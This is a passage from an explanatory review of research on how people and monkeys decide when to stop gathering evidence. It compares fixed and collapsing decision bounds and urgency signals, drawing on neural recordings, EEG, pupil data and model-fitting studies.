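The gain from a falling bound is small, as Ditterich suggested, even with the mixture of 0.7 and 0.5, which is about as favourable to a falling bound as a simple example can be. By the formulas for the random walk, the best fixed bound is 3, and it yields 4.52 right answers in the time of 1,000 samples, including pauses. The falling bound yields 4.54, which is less than half a percent more. People probably could not notice such a small difference from experience.

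In many experiments, people may gain even less by lowering their bounds. Malhotra and colleagues estimated the best bounds for the mixtures of difficulty in nine published experiments, from studies used to compare fixed and falling bounds. They had to guess how informative the stimuli were, so the results are rough, but nearly all the bounds came out close to flat. Those experiments are therefore a poor test of the theory, because even participants who followed the best policy exactly would have seemed to have fixed bounds.

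Advocates of a falling bound can reply that it shouldn't be compared with the best fixed bound. To find the best fixed bound, a person has to know how many cases are hopeless, and many people set their bounds too high anyway. Malhotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which only about 30% of participants set their bounds at the level that earned the most, while most of the others behaved as if errors carried an extra penalty.

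The gain can be large for overcautious people. In the same mixture, a fixed bound of 10 yields 3.53 right answers in the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples. If the person keeps that bound but gives up after 40 samples and chooses whichever option is ahead, the figure rises to about 4.15, an improvement of more than a sixth. A timer that ended decisions at that point would do equally well if the person then chose the option that was ahead instead of guessing. So the calculation supports giving up on long cases, but only weakly supports a gradual fall in the bound.

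People may also lower their bounds without having learned that doing so earns them more. *A Neuro-Fuzzy Model of Time-Varying Decision Boundaries* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2018) describes a game in which a canoe jumps left or right every half second and the player bets on where it will end up. The canoe's position is the running total of the evidence, so the player can see it. In the models that fitted best, most players' bounds already changed with time in the first one-minute block, before they had much chance to find out what earned the most. Khodadadi and colleagues suggest that people bring simple rules to the task, such as answering once the canoe is far from the centre and not spending too long on a trial. If so, people's bounds could fall even though the gain from lowering them is small, and a falling bound would not show that people are maximising their reward.

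## The case for an urgency signal

If people lower their criterion by a simple rule, without having worked out that doing so is beneficial, an urgency signal is one way the brain could carry out that rule. Its advocates disagree about how much urgency contributes to decisions. Anne Churchland, Timothy Hanks, Michael Shadlen, Redmond O'Connell and Simon Kelly think that people accumulate evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model, and that the brain adds an urgency signal to the accumulated evidence. Paul Cisek and David Thura think that people hardly accumulate evidence. In their urgency-gating model, neural activity rises towards a decision mainly because urgency grows.

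### Adding urgency to the evidence

In the additive version, the brain keeps a running total for each option. Evidence for A counts equally against B, so when the total for A is x, the total for B is −x. The brain adds the same urgency signal, u(t), to both totals, and the person chooses the option whose sum first reaches a constant threshold, T.

choose A when x + u(t) ≥ T, which means x ≥ T − u(t)

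choose B when −x + u(t) ≥ T, which means x ≤ −(T − u(t))

These are the rules for a collapsing bound with height T − u(t). Suppose T is 5 in the random walk and urgency grows by 0.1 with each sample. The person then needs a net count of 4 to decide after ten samples, 3 after twenty and 2 after thirty.

Additive urgency and a collapsing bound therefore predict the same choices at the same times, so researchers cannot distinguish them using choices and response times alone, though they might with brain recordings. If the threshold falls, activity at the moment of choice should be lower after a slow decision than after a quick one. If urgency rises instead, activity should end at the same level every time, with less of it due to evidence in slower decisions. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, suggest that a brain might use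 rising urgency because the areas that start the movement can then always respond to the same level of activity.

An urgency signal is equivalent to a collapsing bound only if it adds the same amount to both evidence totals. Extra urgency for A would lower A's bound faster than B's, which amounts to a bias toward A that grows over time.

### Multiplying recent evidence

In urgency gating, a low-pass filter first smooths out rapid fluctuations in the evidence and reduces the influence of old input. The brain then multiplies the result by urgency and compares it with a constant threshold.

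τ × dF/dt = E(t) − F(t)

choose A when F(t) × u(t) ≥ T, and B when F(t) × u(t) ≤ −T

E(t) is the evidence coming in at time t, F(t) is the filtered evidence, and τ is the filter's time constant, which sets how long past evidence continues to affect F(t). Dividing both sides by u(t) shows that the filtered evidence must reach T/u(t). If urgency grows in proportion to time, the person needs half as much evidence at two seconds as at one, and a third as much at three.

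Evidence that arrived s seconds ago keeps a fraction e^(−s/τ) of its original weight. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* gives the time constant τ as under 250 milliseconds. If τ is 200 milliseconds, evidence keeps 37% of its weight after 0.2 seconds, 8% after 0.5 seconds and 0.7% after 1 second. In a running total without leak, evidence would keep its full weight.

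Without an urgency signal, a filter like this would often never produce a decision. If the evidence has a steady strength of 1, the filtered evidence reaches 0.95 in about 600 milliseconds and then levels off, so it never reaches a threshold of 2. If it is multiplied by an urgency signal equal to the elapsed time in seconds, the product reaches 2 after about two seconds, as would a running total of the same evidence. The two models behave alike when the evidence is steady, and Cisek (2023), in *The neural mechanisms of dynamic decisions*, a lecture at the University of Barcelona, argues that nearly all experiments have used steady evidence. Tasks in which the evidence changes partway, through tokens that jump one at a time or brief pulses of motion, can distinguish the models better. The results conflict. Cisek takes them to favour urgency gating, but Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017),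 in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, found that evidence accumulates without much decay.

*On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* points out that the filter in urgency gating is a leaky accumulator with a short memory. Urgency gating therefore differs from a leaky accumulator with a falling bound mainly in how fast the evidence leaks away. The multiplication by u(t) doesn't set it apart, because multiplying a full running total by u(t) would be equivalent to using a bound that collapses as T/u(t).

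### What happens to the noise

Multiplying the evidence by urgency also multiplies the noise. For example, if the drift rate and noise are both 1, with time in seconds, and the filter has a time constant of 200 milliseconds, the filtered evidence settles at an average of 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If urgency equals elapsed time, the product has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.6 at one second, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.7 at three seconds.

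The ratio of evidence to noise is the same at both times, but both have grown while the threshold has stayed the same. With thresholds at +2 and −2, the chance that the product is past the wrong threshold is 3% at one second and 15% at three seconds, ignoring that many decisions would already have ended. Additive urgency leaves the fluctuations at their original size but reduces the distance they must cover to reach a threshold.

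The short memory has a larger drawback. The next table assumes that a person must answer at a set time and chooses whichever option is ahead, either in a running total of all the evidence or in the filtered evidence.

| Time of the answer | Right with a full running total | Right with filtered evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 seconds | 76% | 72% |
| 1 second | 84% | 74% |
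| 2 seconds | 92% | 74% |
| 4 seconds | 98% | 74% |

Noise in a running total averages out as evidence comes in, but the filter averages over only the last few hundred milliseconds. Someone who relies on filtered evidence can still do better than 74% by waiting for an unusually strong burst. But they cannot combine many weak pieces of evidence into strong evidence, which is the main reason to deliberate.

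### Why forget early evidence?

Cisek's first answer is that the world changes. Suppose someone sees steady evidence for A for two seconds, then equally strong evidence for B. A running total takes another two seconds to return to zero, while filtered evidence with a time constant of 200 milliseconds takes 0.14 seconds. An animal chasing prey or crossing a road may gain more from this quick response than it loses by forgetting earlier evidence.

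Cisek also argues that much of a full total would be repetition. One of the lecture's examples is buying more newspapers, where a second copy of the same paper contains no further news. By Bayes' rule, each sample should count only for what could not be predicted from earlier samples. A crude way to do this is to count only the change since the last sample. If three readings in a row are 2, 3 and 3, the changes are 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3, the latest reading, whereas a full total would be 8. If the person also treats rapid fluctuations as noise and smooths them out, the result is close to a low-pass filter.

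The strength of this argument depends on the source of the noise. When someone stares at a blurred sign, later glances may give the same information as the first. In the random walk, each piece of evidence is a fresh draw, so discarding it loses information, as the table shows. The standard laboratory task uses a cloud of randomly moving dots, which is closer to the random walk because new random movements keep appearing. A long memory should therefore help in that task.

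Cisek justifies urgency by the rate of reward, as others justify a falling bound. That rate also depends on how long the animal takes to move, so Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) propose in *The Urge to Decide and Act* that one urgency signal governs both the commitment to an action and the vigour of the movement. Unlike a collapsing bound alone, this theory predicts that people and animals should move faster when urgency is higher, even though the movement comes after the choice.

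### Build-up in monkey parietal cortex

Most of the early recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements. A neuron there responds to targets in one part of the visual field. Experimenters train a monkey to report the direction of moving dots by looking at a target, and they place one of the targets in the neuron's part of the visual field. The neuron fires faster as evidence for that target builds up. To find urgency, researchers average the firing over trials in which the dots moved in different directions, so that the effects of evidence largely cancel. If the average still rises with time, something other than evidence is raising it.

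Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008), in *Decision-making with multiple alternatives*, recorded 70 LIP neurons in two monkeys that chose between two or four directions of motion. On some trials the dots moved at random, so there was no correct answer. Firing still rose, even when the researchers averaged trials that ended in different choices. Chance runs of motion towards the neuron's own target therefore can't explain the rise, which Churchland and colleagues interpret as urgency.

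The rise was steeper with two options than with four, by about 51 spikes per second for each second that passed. Firing also started about 16 spikes per second lower with four options, but reached the same level by the end. Evidence therefore had to supply more of the increase in firing in the harder task, and the monkeys did take longer. Stronger motion sped up the rise by about the same amount in both tasks, so the added options seem to have changed the urgency but not the effect of the evidence. But the researchers measured these slopes over only 130 milliseconds near the start of each decision, so little can be concluded from them about what happens later.

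Hanks and colleagues varied the time pressure on two monkeys. In one condition, the monkeys got juice right after a correct answer. In the other, the juice never came sooner than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, so they gained nothing by rushing. The monkeys took about 170 milliseconds longer in the second condition and made fewer errors. The researchers fitted a model with fixed bounds to each condition and estimated that the monkeys needed 43% less evidence under time pressure.

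The researchers then examined 70 LIP neurons, half in each condition, to see how the monkeys had lowered the requirement. Just before the eye movement, firing reached the same level in both conditions. The part of the firing that did not depend on the evidence was higher under speed pressure, and it grew during the decision in both conditions. Additive urgency predicts this pattern, which counts against a moving threshold.

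Hanks and colleagues also tested whether the signal was large enough to explain the monkeys' behavior. They converted the urgency measured in the neurons into a bound, using a single scaling factor, and kept everything else the same across conditions. The model closely reproduced the monkeys' accuracy and average response times. They compared it with versions that used only part of the signal and scored each for misfit, with lower scores meaning a better fit.

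| Part of the urgency signal in the model | Misfit, monkey D | Misfit, monkey E |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level only | 664 | 340 |
| Growth over time only | 124 | 174 |
| Both | 71 | 170 |

The model in the first row, which performs badly, describes a monkey that starts closer to the threshold and has the same threshold throughout the decision. This result is some of the best evidence that the criterion falls within a decision as well as between conditions, because Hanks and colleagues estimated the size of the change from neural activity rather than from the behaviour it had to explain. But they fitted only choices and average response times for correct answers, leaving out response times for errors and the full spread of response times.

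### Premotor cortex and the basal ganglia

Thura and Cisek used the tokens task, in which the experimenter can calculate at any moment how likely each answer is to be right. In recordings from monkeys in 2014, which Cisek describes in the lecture, they found 124 cells in the dorsal premotor cortex and 137 in the primary motor cortex whose activity reflected both the evidence and the growing urgency. Both areas help to prepare arm movements. Thura and Cisek measured the urgency from the cells' firing when the evidence was evenly balanced. It rose with time and was higher in blocks of trials that put the monkeys under more pressure to be quick.

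The simplest version of urgency gating multiplies the evidence by urgency, so it has trouble explaining why firing in premotor cells rises when the evidence is balanced. Balanced evidence has a value of zero, and multiplying it by any amount of urgency still gives zero. Explaining the rise seems to require an urgency signal that is added to the evidence, as well as or instead of one that multiplies it.

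Cisek thinks the urgency comes from the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start and energise movements. When Cisek's group reduced the activity of all the cells recorded in monkeys to a few main patterns, the four largest corresponded to commitment, evidence, and the starting level and slope of urgency. Activity in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, varied mostly with urgency, while activity in the prefrontal cortex varied mostly with the evidence. The monkeys' reaching movements also changed with urgency at the time of the decision, as the theory predicts.

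### Human brain signals under a deadline

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, but they can measure how far someone has prepared to move each hand. A rhythm of 8 to 14 cycles per second over the motor cortex weakens as a person prepares to press a button with the opposite hand. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record this rhythm from the scalps of 21 people as they judged moving dots. In half of the blocks they could take as long as they liked, but in the other half the penalty for answering after 1.4 seconds was ten times the penalty for a mistake.

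Under the deadline, the median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. Accuracy fell most for the latest answers. By 1.4 seconds, people were right about half the time, as if they no longer needed any evidence to answer.

The brain signals looked much like those in monkeys. Both hands were more prepared under the deadline before the dots appeared. When people responded, preparation of the hand they used had reached the same level in both conditions, whether the answer came early or late. The other hand was more prepared under the deadline, and the gap between the hands narrowed as decisions went on. A push towards both responses would have this effect. But the narrowing was only just statistically significant, and it did not appear when people had unlimited time.

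Pupil size gave a clearer result. Pupils widen with arousal, and some theorists link their size to chemical signals that raise the gain of neurons throughout the brain, so the same input produces a larger response. In a second group of 23 people, pupils were wider before the decision started if there was a deadline, and they widened further the longer the decision took. The best model of the pupil data had an input that climbed throughout the decision under the deadline but stayed constant without one. Murphy and colleagues built a simple neural network in which rising gain alone reproduced both the behaviour and the build-up towards both responses. Because the network's units strongly excited themselves, higher gain could raise activity even when neither option had a clear lead. The network also worked reasonably well with a short memory, so these data do not establish whether people accumulate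 evidence.

People's urgency did not match the task well. To earn them the most, the signal would have stayed flat for most of the decision, then risen sharply shortly before the deadline. In nearly everyone, the fitted signal instead rose in roughly a straight line, so they accepted weaker evidence well before they had to. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the brain may have trouble producing a sharper rise.

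In *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Steinemann, O'Connell and Kelly (2018) asked where in the brain urgency acts. Sixteen people judged which of two overlaid striped patterns had the higher contrast, and a coloured cue before each trial indicated whether to favour speed or accuracy. The researchers tracked the brain's response to the patterns, its preparation to move each hand, and a positive voltage over the top of the head that builds up with evidence even when people do not have to move.

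Preparation of the chosen hand again reached a constant level, and speed cues raised preparation of both hands from the start. The voltage that tracks accumulated evidence did not start higher after a speed cue, so urgency seems to enter when the brain prepares a movement, after it has added up the evidence. This voltage was also lower at the end of slow decisions than at the end of most faster ones, even on trials with accuracy cues.

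If the voltage measures the running total, this shows almost directly that people accept less evidence later on. Variation in difficulty cannot explain it, because under a fixed bound even the hardest cases end at the full amount. However, a timer could explain it, because if time ran out on some slow decisions while the total was still low, the average voltage at the end of slow decisions would be lower even if the bound stayed fixed for the rest.

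The speed cues also sharpened the visual cortex's response to the difference between the two patterns, an effect not expected from urgency alone. The sharper response made up for some of the lost accuracy. Murphy and colleagues' proposal that gain rises across the brain only partly fits this finding, because Steinemann and colleagues saw the push towards both answers only in the motor signals.

In *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions*, 17 people judged moving dots under very tight deadlines, after a cue showed which answer would earn more points if correct. Motor preparation for both hands began to build before the dots appeared, when there was no evidence to accumulate or for urgency to multiply. The paper presents this as support for additive urgency. The build-up started earlier for the more valuable answer but was steeper for the other one. Because urgency differed between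 the two answers, the equivalent collapsing bounds would not have fallen symmetrically.

### Is the build-up really urgency?

The constant level of firing before a choice is an average over many neurons that behave differently. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed recordings of 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys. Just before the choice, some of the neurons that responded to the chosen target fired more if the motion had been strong, and others fired more the longer the decision had taken. Given one fast and one slow decision, a statistical decoder could identify the slow one 85% of the time from activity just before the choice.

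These neurons still carry information about elapsed time, as an urgency signal requires. But researchers who record a few dozen neurons, one at a time, could find more or less urgency depending on which kinds they happen to sample. Zylberberg and Shadlen interpret the mixture as a basis for confidence, since strong motion and a quick decision both make a right answer more likely.

In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the moment of stopping from the choice. Two monkeys watched moving dots and looked at a neutral blue target when they were ready to decide, which made the dots disappear. They later reported the direction by looking at one of two red targets. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions.

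Largely different neurons signalled when the monkey would stop and what it would choose. Of the neurons that contributed to either signal, only 14% in one monkey and 27% in the other contributed to both. The stopping signal rose in much the same way whichever direction the monkey went on to choose, as an urgency signal would be expected to. But it depended on more than elapsed time. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, fluctuations in the choice signal increasingly predicted later ones in the stopping signal, and a model in which the monkeys stopped at a preset time explained their behaviour much less well than one based on evidence. Urgency, strictly speaking, depends only on time, so a signal that rises in the same way for both choices may not be urgency, because it can still depend on how strong the evidence is.

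Other researchers doubt that LIP firing represents accumulated evidence. *Evidence or Confidence* suggests that it may represent confidence instead. This would explain why firing started lower with four options in Churchland and colleagues' experiment, since a monkey that has seen nothing yet has a 25% chance of being right with four options and a 50% chance with two. The rise on trials without motion is harder to explain this way. If each neuron tracked the probability that its own target was correct, gains on some trials should cancel losses on others.

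In *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP*, Seideman, Stanford and Salinas (2022) trained two monkeys to judge motion under severe time pressure. As more evidence came in, the monkeys' choices became much more accurate, but the difference in LIP activity between the two targets became weaker. They think the activity reflected the monkeys' attention, which had moved away from the dots. If attention can drive LIP firing, some of the rise in firing in other experiments might also come from attention to the targets as the response gets closer.

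*Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* notes that activity that ramps up with evidence also appears in the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus, so LIP might only pass on a decision made elsewhere. The paper's own conclusion, as its title says, is that the accumulation happens in the parietal cortex. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* warns more generally that many brain signals correlate with a person's choices without producing them. The human EEG studies partly avoid this problem by measuring several signals at once and timing them against the response, but they still show only correlations. None of these experiments changed the urgency signal directly to see whether the criterion moved.

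### Trained monkeys and untrained people

The monkeys in these experiments had far more practice than any human participant, and it may have taught them to accept weaker evidence as a trial went on. Hanks and colleagues' monkeys first learned a version of the task in which the experimenter decided how long the dots stayed on, then worked for many daily sessions under each kind of time pressure. When the dots had no coherent motion, the monkeys received juice on half of the trials whatever they chose, so waiting only wasted time.

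Both monkeys also kept answering slowly for several sessions after the researchers removed the delay that had encouraged accuracy. One took 15 sessions to speed up after a further change to the rules. The other sped up only after three sessions in which the dots vanished after 600 milliseconds on half of the trials, which directly trained it not to wait for more evidence. The researchers found similar behaviour and similar effects before and after this retraining, so they pooled the neurons recorded in both periods.

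Murphy and colleagues note that earlier model comparisons had found some support for a falling criterion in highly trained monkeys, but little in people who were mostly new to the task. Their own participants showed urgency with only a short practice and one test session, so long training cannot be necessary. However, these participants did practise until they had a good sense of when the deadline would fall, and the penalty for missing it was heavy. Murphy and colleagues think many earlier experiments gave people too little reason to hurry.

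## What response times and errors can show

Most experiments on human decisions include no brain recordings, so researchers infer the bound by fitting models to hundreds or thousands of choices and response times. They disagree about whether such data can reveal the bound's shape.

### Late errors and the slow tail

Most of the information about the bound comes from two features of the data. One is accuracy at each response time among trials of the same difficulty. Accuracy declines with response time if the bound falls, but it can also decline under a fixed bound if the drift rate varies between trials. The other is the slow tail, the small share of responses that take much longer than the rest.

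In the random walk, once a decision has lasted more than a few samples, the chance that the next sample ends it depends on the height of the bound and the quality of the samples, but not on how long the decision has already taken. The table gives the average share of undecided cases that each further sample ends.

| Bound | Samples right with probability 0.6 | Samples right with probability 0.52 |
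|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 31% | 29% |

When each sample has a 0.6 chance of favoring the correct answer, someone with a fixed bound of 5 finishes 7% of the remaining decisions with each new sample, so a few decisions take a very long time. If the bound falls to 2, the share rises to 31% and hardly any decisions last much longer. Boehm and colleagues describe a falling bound as partly truncating the skewed distribution of response times, which matters most when the evidence is weak.

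Variation in difficulty, modelled as a variable drift rate, lengthens the tail of the response-time distribution. The decisions still unfinished after a long time are mostly hard ones, so the share of them that ends with each sample drops from 7% towards 5%. Both a variable drift rate and a falling bound make slow answers less accurate, but only the falling bound shortens the tail.

That is often enough to tell them apart when the bound falls steeply. A fall from 5 to 4 is harder to detect because it raises the share only from 7% to 9%, and the difference is in the slowest responses, of which researchers have the fewest. They can also fit part of the difference with a fixed-bound model by adjusting its other parameters.

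### Two large comparisons

*Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, by Hawkins and colleagues, was the first large attempt to settle the question by fitting both models to many data sets. It covered humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. The fixed bound did better overall, and the exceptions seemed to depend on the task and the procedure, including how much practice the participants had. Hawkins and colleagues also concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated how hard it is to choose between the two models, which casts doubt on some of the earlier results.

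Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016), in *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, analysed data from people in four new experiments on judging number and two published experiments with moving dots. They first compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. The penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of responses, so with 1,000 responses each extra parameter adds 6.9 points. A lower BIC is better, and the fixed-bound model had the lower BIC in all six experiments.

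A penalty that only counts parameters can mislead, because some parameters add much more flexibility than others. Voskuilen and colleagues therefore also compared the models by simulation. They generated artificial data from each fitted model, fitted both models to all of it, and checked which model's data gave a difference in fit closer to the one in the real data. In five of the six experiments, this method favoured either fixed bounds or bounds that hardly fell.

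These results are the strongest evidence for a fixed bound, but they come from tasks much like those for which Malhotra and colleagues calculated that the optimal bound is nearly flat. They show what people do without time pressure, and people may still lower their bound under a deadline.

### Deadlines, practice and delay

In *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018) had participants judge moving dots, in their own time on some trials and at a signal on others. The experiment mixed both kinds of trial with several strengths of motion. The data strongly favoured a falling bound, which Palestro and colleagues attribute to the mixture.

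Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen found in 2020 that telling people to hurry changed the height of the bound, while imposing a deadline changed how fast it fell. This fits the theory that a deadline makes it worthwhile to lower the bound during a decision.

Deadlines also complicate the analysis, because researchers commonly discard trials that end without an answer, and this can make a fixed bound appear to fall. In *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation*, Leng, Fengler and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 decisions at a time with a fixed bound and a deadline of 1.25 seconds. They discarded the decisions that missed the deadline, then fitted a model whose bound could fall linearly. The fitted bound stayed nearly flat when about 1% of trials were missing, but fell when about 5% were. They cite the study by Katsimpokis and colleagues as one of several that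 discarded such trials.

A deadline cuts off the slowest responses, so a model fitted only to the remaining trials can show a collapsing bound even when the true bound is constant. If the true bound does fall, discarding missed trials makes the fall look steeper than it is and shrinks the estimated difference between conditions with steep and gentle falls. Leng and colleagues correct the error by including in the fit the probability that a decision misses the deadline. Without that correction, part of the collapse that researchers find under deadlines may come from the analysis.

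*When humans behave like monkeys* (Evans and Hawkins, 2019) found that people made speeded decisions more efficiently after extensive practice and with delayed feedback, two conditions that are routine for laboratory monkeys. *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model* (Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists this experiment among those that found nearly symmetrical response-time distributions, with little of the long tail that a fixed bound predicts. The differences between monkeys and people in earlier comparisons may therefore be due more to how experimenters train and reward them than to their species.

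### Four people and a hidden deadline

Kira and colleagues wrote their version of the Bellman equation for the most detailed recent experiment. Four young adults judged moving dots at six strengths of common motion, from 0% to 51%, and saw their points per minute after every trial. They practised until their performance was stable.

After ten baseline sessions of 13 minutes each, Kira and colleagues made slow decisions riskier without telling the participants. For the next twenty sessions, a random half of the trials had a hidden deadline. If the person had not answered by then, the trial stopped, just as it did when they blinked or looked away. The deadlines came from a distribution tailored to each person, set to cancel about 10% of trials if that person kept answering as before. The final ten sessions had no deadlines.

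The participants' response times fell by an average of 34% when there was no common motion and 9% when the motion was strongest, and fewer than 5% of trials were cancelled. Three of the four participants sped up by 15% to 40% within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only when the data from all four were pooled.

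Kira and colleagues based these comparisons only on trials without a deadline, excluding even the deadline trials in which the person answered in time. The slow tail of the response times was therefore intact, and the problem that Leng and colleagues describe did not arise.

A person who began each trial with a lower bound and kept it fixed would also speed up most on the hardest trials, so the uneven speeding does not by itself show that the bound fell during decisions. If a person lowers a fixed bound by a fifth, decision time drops by 36% when the evidence is uninformative, because it is then proportional to the square of the bound. When the evidence is strong, decision time drops by only about 20%, and total response time by less, because non-decision time stays the same.

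Accuracy at each response time is more informative. At the same strength of motion, faster answers were more accurate than slower ones even before the deadlines, and the decline was steeper once the deadlines began. A variable drift rate could explain the decline in the baseline sessions, but it is more difficult to explain the steepening that way. By the formula given earlier for a fixed bound and a variable drift rate, lowering the bound shrinks the log odds of a correct answer by the same proportion at every response time. This makes the decline shallower wherever accuracy is below about 82%.

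To estimate the bound, most researchers choose a shape in advance, such as a straight line or an exponential curve, and fit its parameters. Kira and colleagues instead inferred the shape from the response times. In the random walk, if each sample is right with probability 0.6 and nobody stops after the first, 52% of totals are at +2 or −2 after the second sample. The rest are back at zero. If 52% of decisions end at that point, the bound must be at 2. If none do, it must be higher.

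The full method repeats this step every half millisecond:

1. Guess how strongly the motion drives the evidence, and the average and spread of non-decision time. Subtract the average from every response time to get the distribution of decision times.
2. Start all the totals at zero and calculate how they spread out over the next half millisecond at each strength of motion.
3. Find the height of the bound at which the right share of totals, across all strengths combined, would stop at that moment.
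4. Remove those totals and go back to the second step, until every decision has ended.
5. Score the guess by how well it predicts the choices and response times at each strength, and search for a better one.

The model has only three free parameters, but it is more flexible than that number suggests because the bound can take almost any shape needed to fit the response times. A good fit to the overall distribution of response times therefore does not test the model. The same bound must also predict accuracy and the separate response time distributions for each strength of motion, and it predicted both well.

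Kira and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover known bounds from simulated data, a test called model recovery. They simulated flat bounds, exponentially falling bounds and bounds that rose and fell in waves. The method recovered all three, although it slightly underestimated the spread of non-decision time. None of the simulations let the drift rate vary between trials of equal strength, so they don't test the main rival explanation. The method might still work if the drift rate varied, since that would lengthen the slow tail of response times, and a longer tail would raise the estimated bound.

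In the real data, the bounds fell during decisions in both phases, and they were lower once the deadlines began. The change in the bounds accounted for nearly all of the increase in speed. When the deadlines ended, three people slowed down again, but not quite to their original pace.

The shape of the bound's decline differed from person to person. For three of the four people, stretching or shrinking their own earlier bound predicted their bound under deadlines better than doing the same with anyone else's. Kira and colleagues call this preliminary.

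They also calculate that the participants earned about 99% of the maximum possible. But participants could earn almost as much with a well-chosen fixed bound as with the best falling one, so this figure is weaker support for the theory than it sounds.

The study had only four participants. Each made thousands of decisions, so the estimates for these four are fairly precise. But such a small group of trained people who watched their points per minute cannot show how common a falling bound is, or whether a beginner would have one.

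### A falling bound mistaken for control

Fitting a model without a collapsing bound can mislead researchers as much as finding a collapse that isn't there. In 2020, Vassena and colleagues gave 22 people 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of abstract images whose monetary values they had learned. They fitted a model whose bounds stayed constant during each choice but could differ between easy and hard choices, and found lower bounds for the hard ones. They took this as evidence of a new kind of mental control, in which people invigorate their response to a difficult choice to meet the deadline.

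Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, reanalysed the data with a model whose bound could fall during each choice. This improved the fit by roughly 1,200 points on the deviance information criterion, which, like BIC, weighs fit against complexity. People clearly gave unequal weight to the two images in a pair, and allowing for this in the model improved the fit by 119 points. With these changes, the original finding disappeared. If anything, people had higher bounds for hard choices.

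The random walk easily reproduces the false result. Suppose the bound falls from 5 to 2 in the same way on every trial. Easy choices finish early, when the bound is still near 5, and hard ones finish late, when it is closer to 2. A researcher who assumes one fixed bound for easy choices and another for hard ones will estimate a lower bound for the hard ones, even though the bound falls the same way for both.

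Ritz and colleagues confirmed this by simulating choices from a different model, in which two leaky totals inhibit each other and the bound falls at the same rate whatever the options. When they fitted the original fixed-bound model to these simulated choices, the fit again gave lower bounds for hard choices. The model with competing totals also fitted participants' real choices better than the best diffusion model, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a falling bound than for any one account of how people accumulate evidence.

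Ritz and colleagues checked the model comparison for bias by simulating forty data sets from each of three fitted models and running the same comparison on them. The comparison tended to favor the falling bound even when a fixed bound had produced the data. But this false advantage was about a tenth of the size of the falling bound's advantage in the real data, so bias is unlikely to explain the result.

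Models with a fixed bound predicted the wrong distribution of response times here, even with a variable drift rate. Ging-Jehli, Cavanagh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics*, using a task that varied the conflict between options. A falling bound with a flexible shape fit the slow tail of the response times better than a fixed bound with the usual variability parameters.

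### Decisions in traffic

*Knowing When to Move*, the review of traffic decisions, includes five comparisons of fixed and falling bounds, and their results are as mixed as those from the laboratory. A falling bound fitted better than a fixed one for pedestrians who had less and less time to cross. For drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, only a model with a falling bound reproduced the pattern of response times. The other three comparisons gave the fixed bound at least some support.

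In two of the publications in the review, people required the least evidence when an approaching vehicle was a moderate time away, and more when it was very near or very far. Because the vehicle gets nearer while the person is deciding, a bound that depends on its arrival time will change during the decision even if the person ignores how long they have been deliberating. A fitted bound that falls with time could therefore reflect either the vehicle's approach or growing impatience.

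### What a sound comparison needs

A model comparison has to include the serious alternatives. In *Testing optimal timing*, Bhui (2019) found that a falling bound based on the formula by Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki did much better than a flat one. But Bhui left out the variability parameters that defenders of a fixed bound rely on, because extra parameters make a falling bound harder to identify. How people tally evidence matters too. *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion of Collapsing Choice* showed that a race between separate totals can look like a collapse when the fitted model represents evidence differently. The paper also reports that this mismatch distorts estimates of how drift rates and bounds differ between conditions.

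A wrong estimate of non-decision time, the time spent on seeing and moving, can distort the estimated bound, and a better fitting algorithm cannot remove this problem. Suppose non-decision time is 0.3 seconds and the bound has a height of 2/(1 + t) after t seconds of deciding. Someone who answers after one second has been deciding for 0.7 seconds and stops at a height of 1.18. If non-decision time is instead 0.2 seconds and the bound is 2.22/(1 + 1.11t), the same answer also comes at a height of 1.18, and the two bounds match at every other response time. An error of 0.1 seconds in non-decision time therefore changes both the estimated starting height of the bound and the estimated speed of its fall.

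Rasanan and colleagues simulated sets of 500 decisions and could not recover the bound's starting height from choices and response times alone. Recovery became much better when they added a noisy measurement of non-decision time for each trial, of the kind researchers can extract from EEG. Kira and colleagues recovered the bound in simulations without such measurements, perhaps because all six motion strengths shared a single bound, which constrained its shape.

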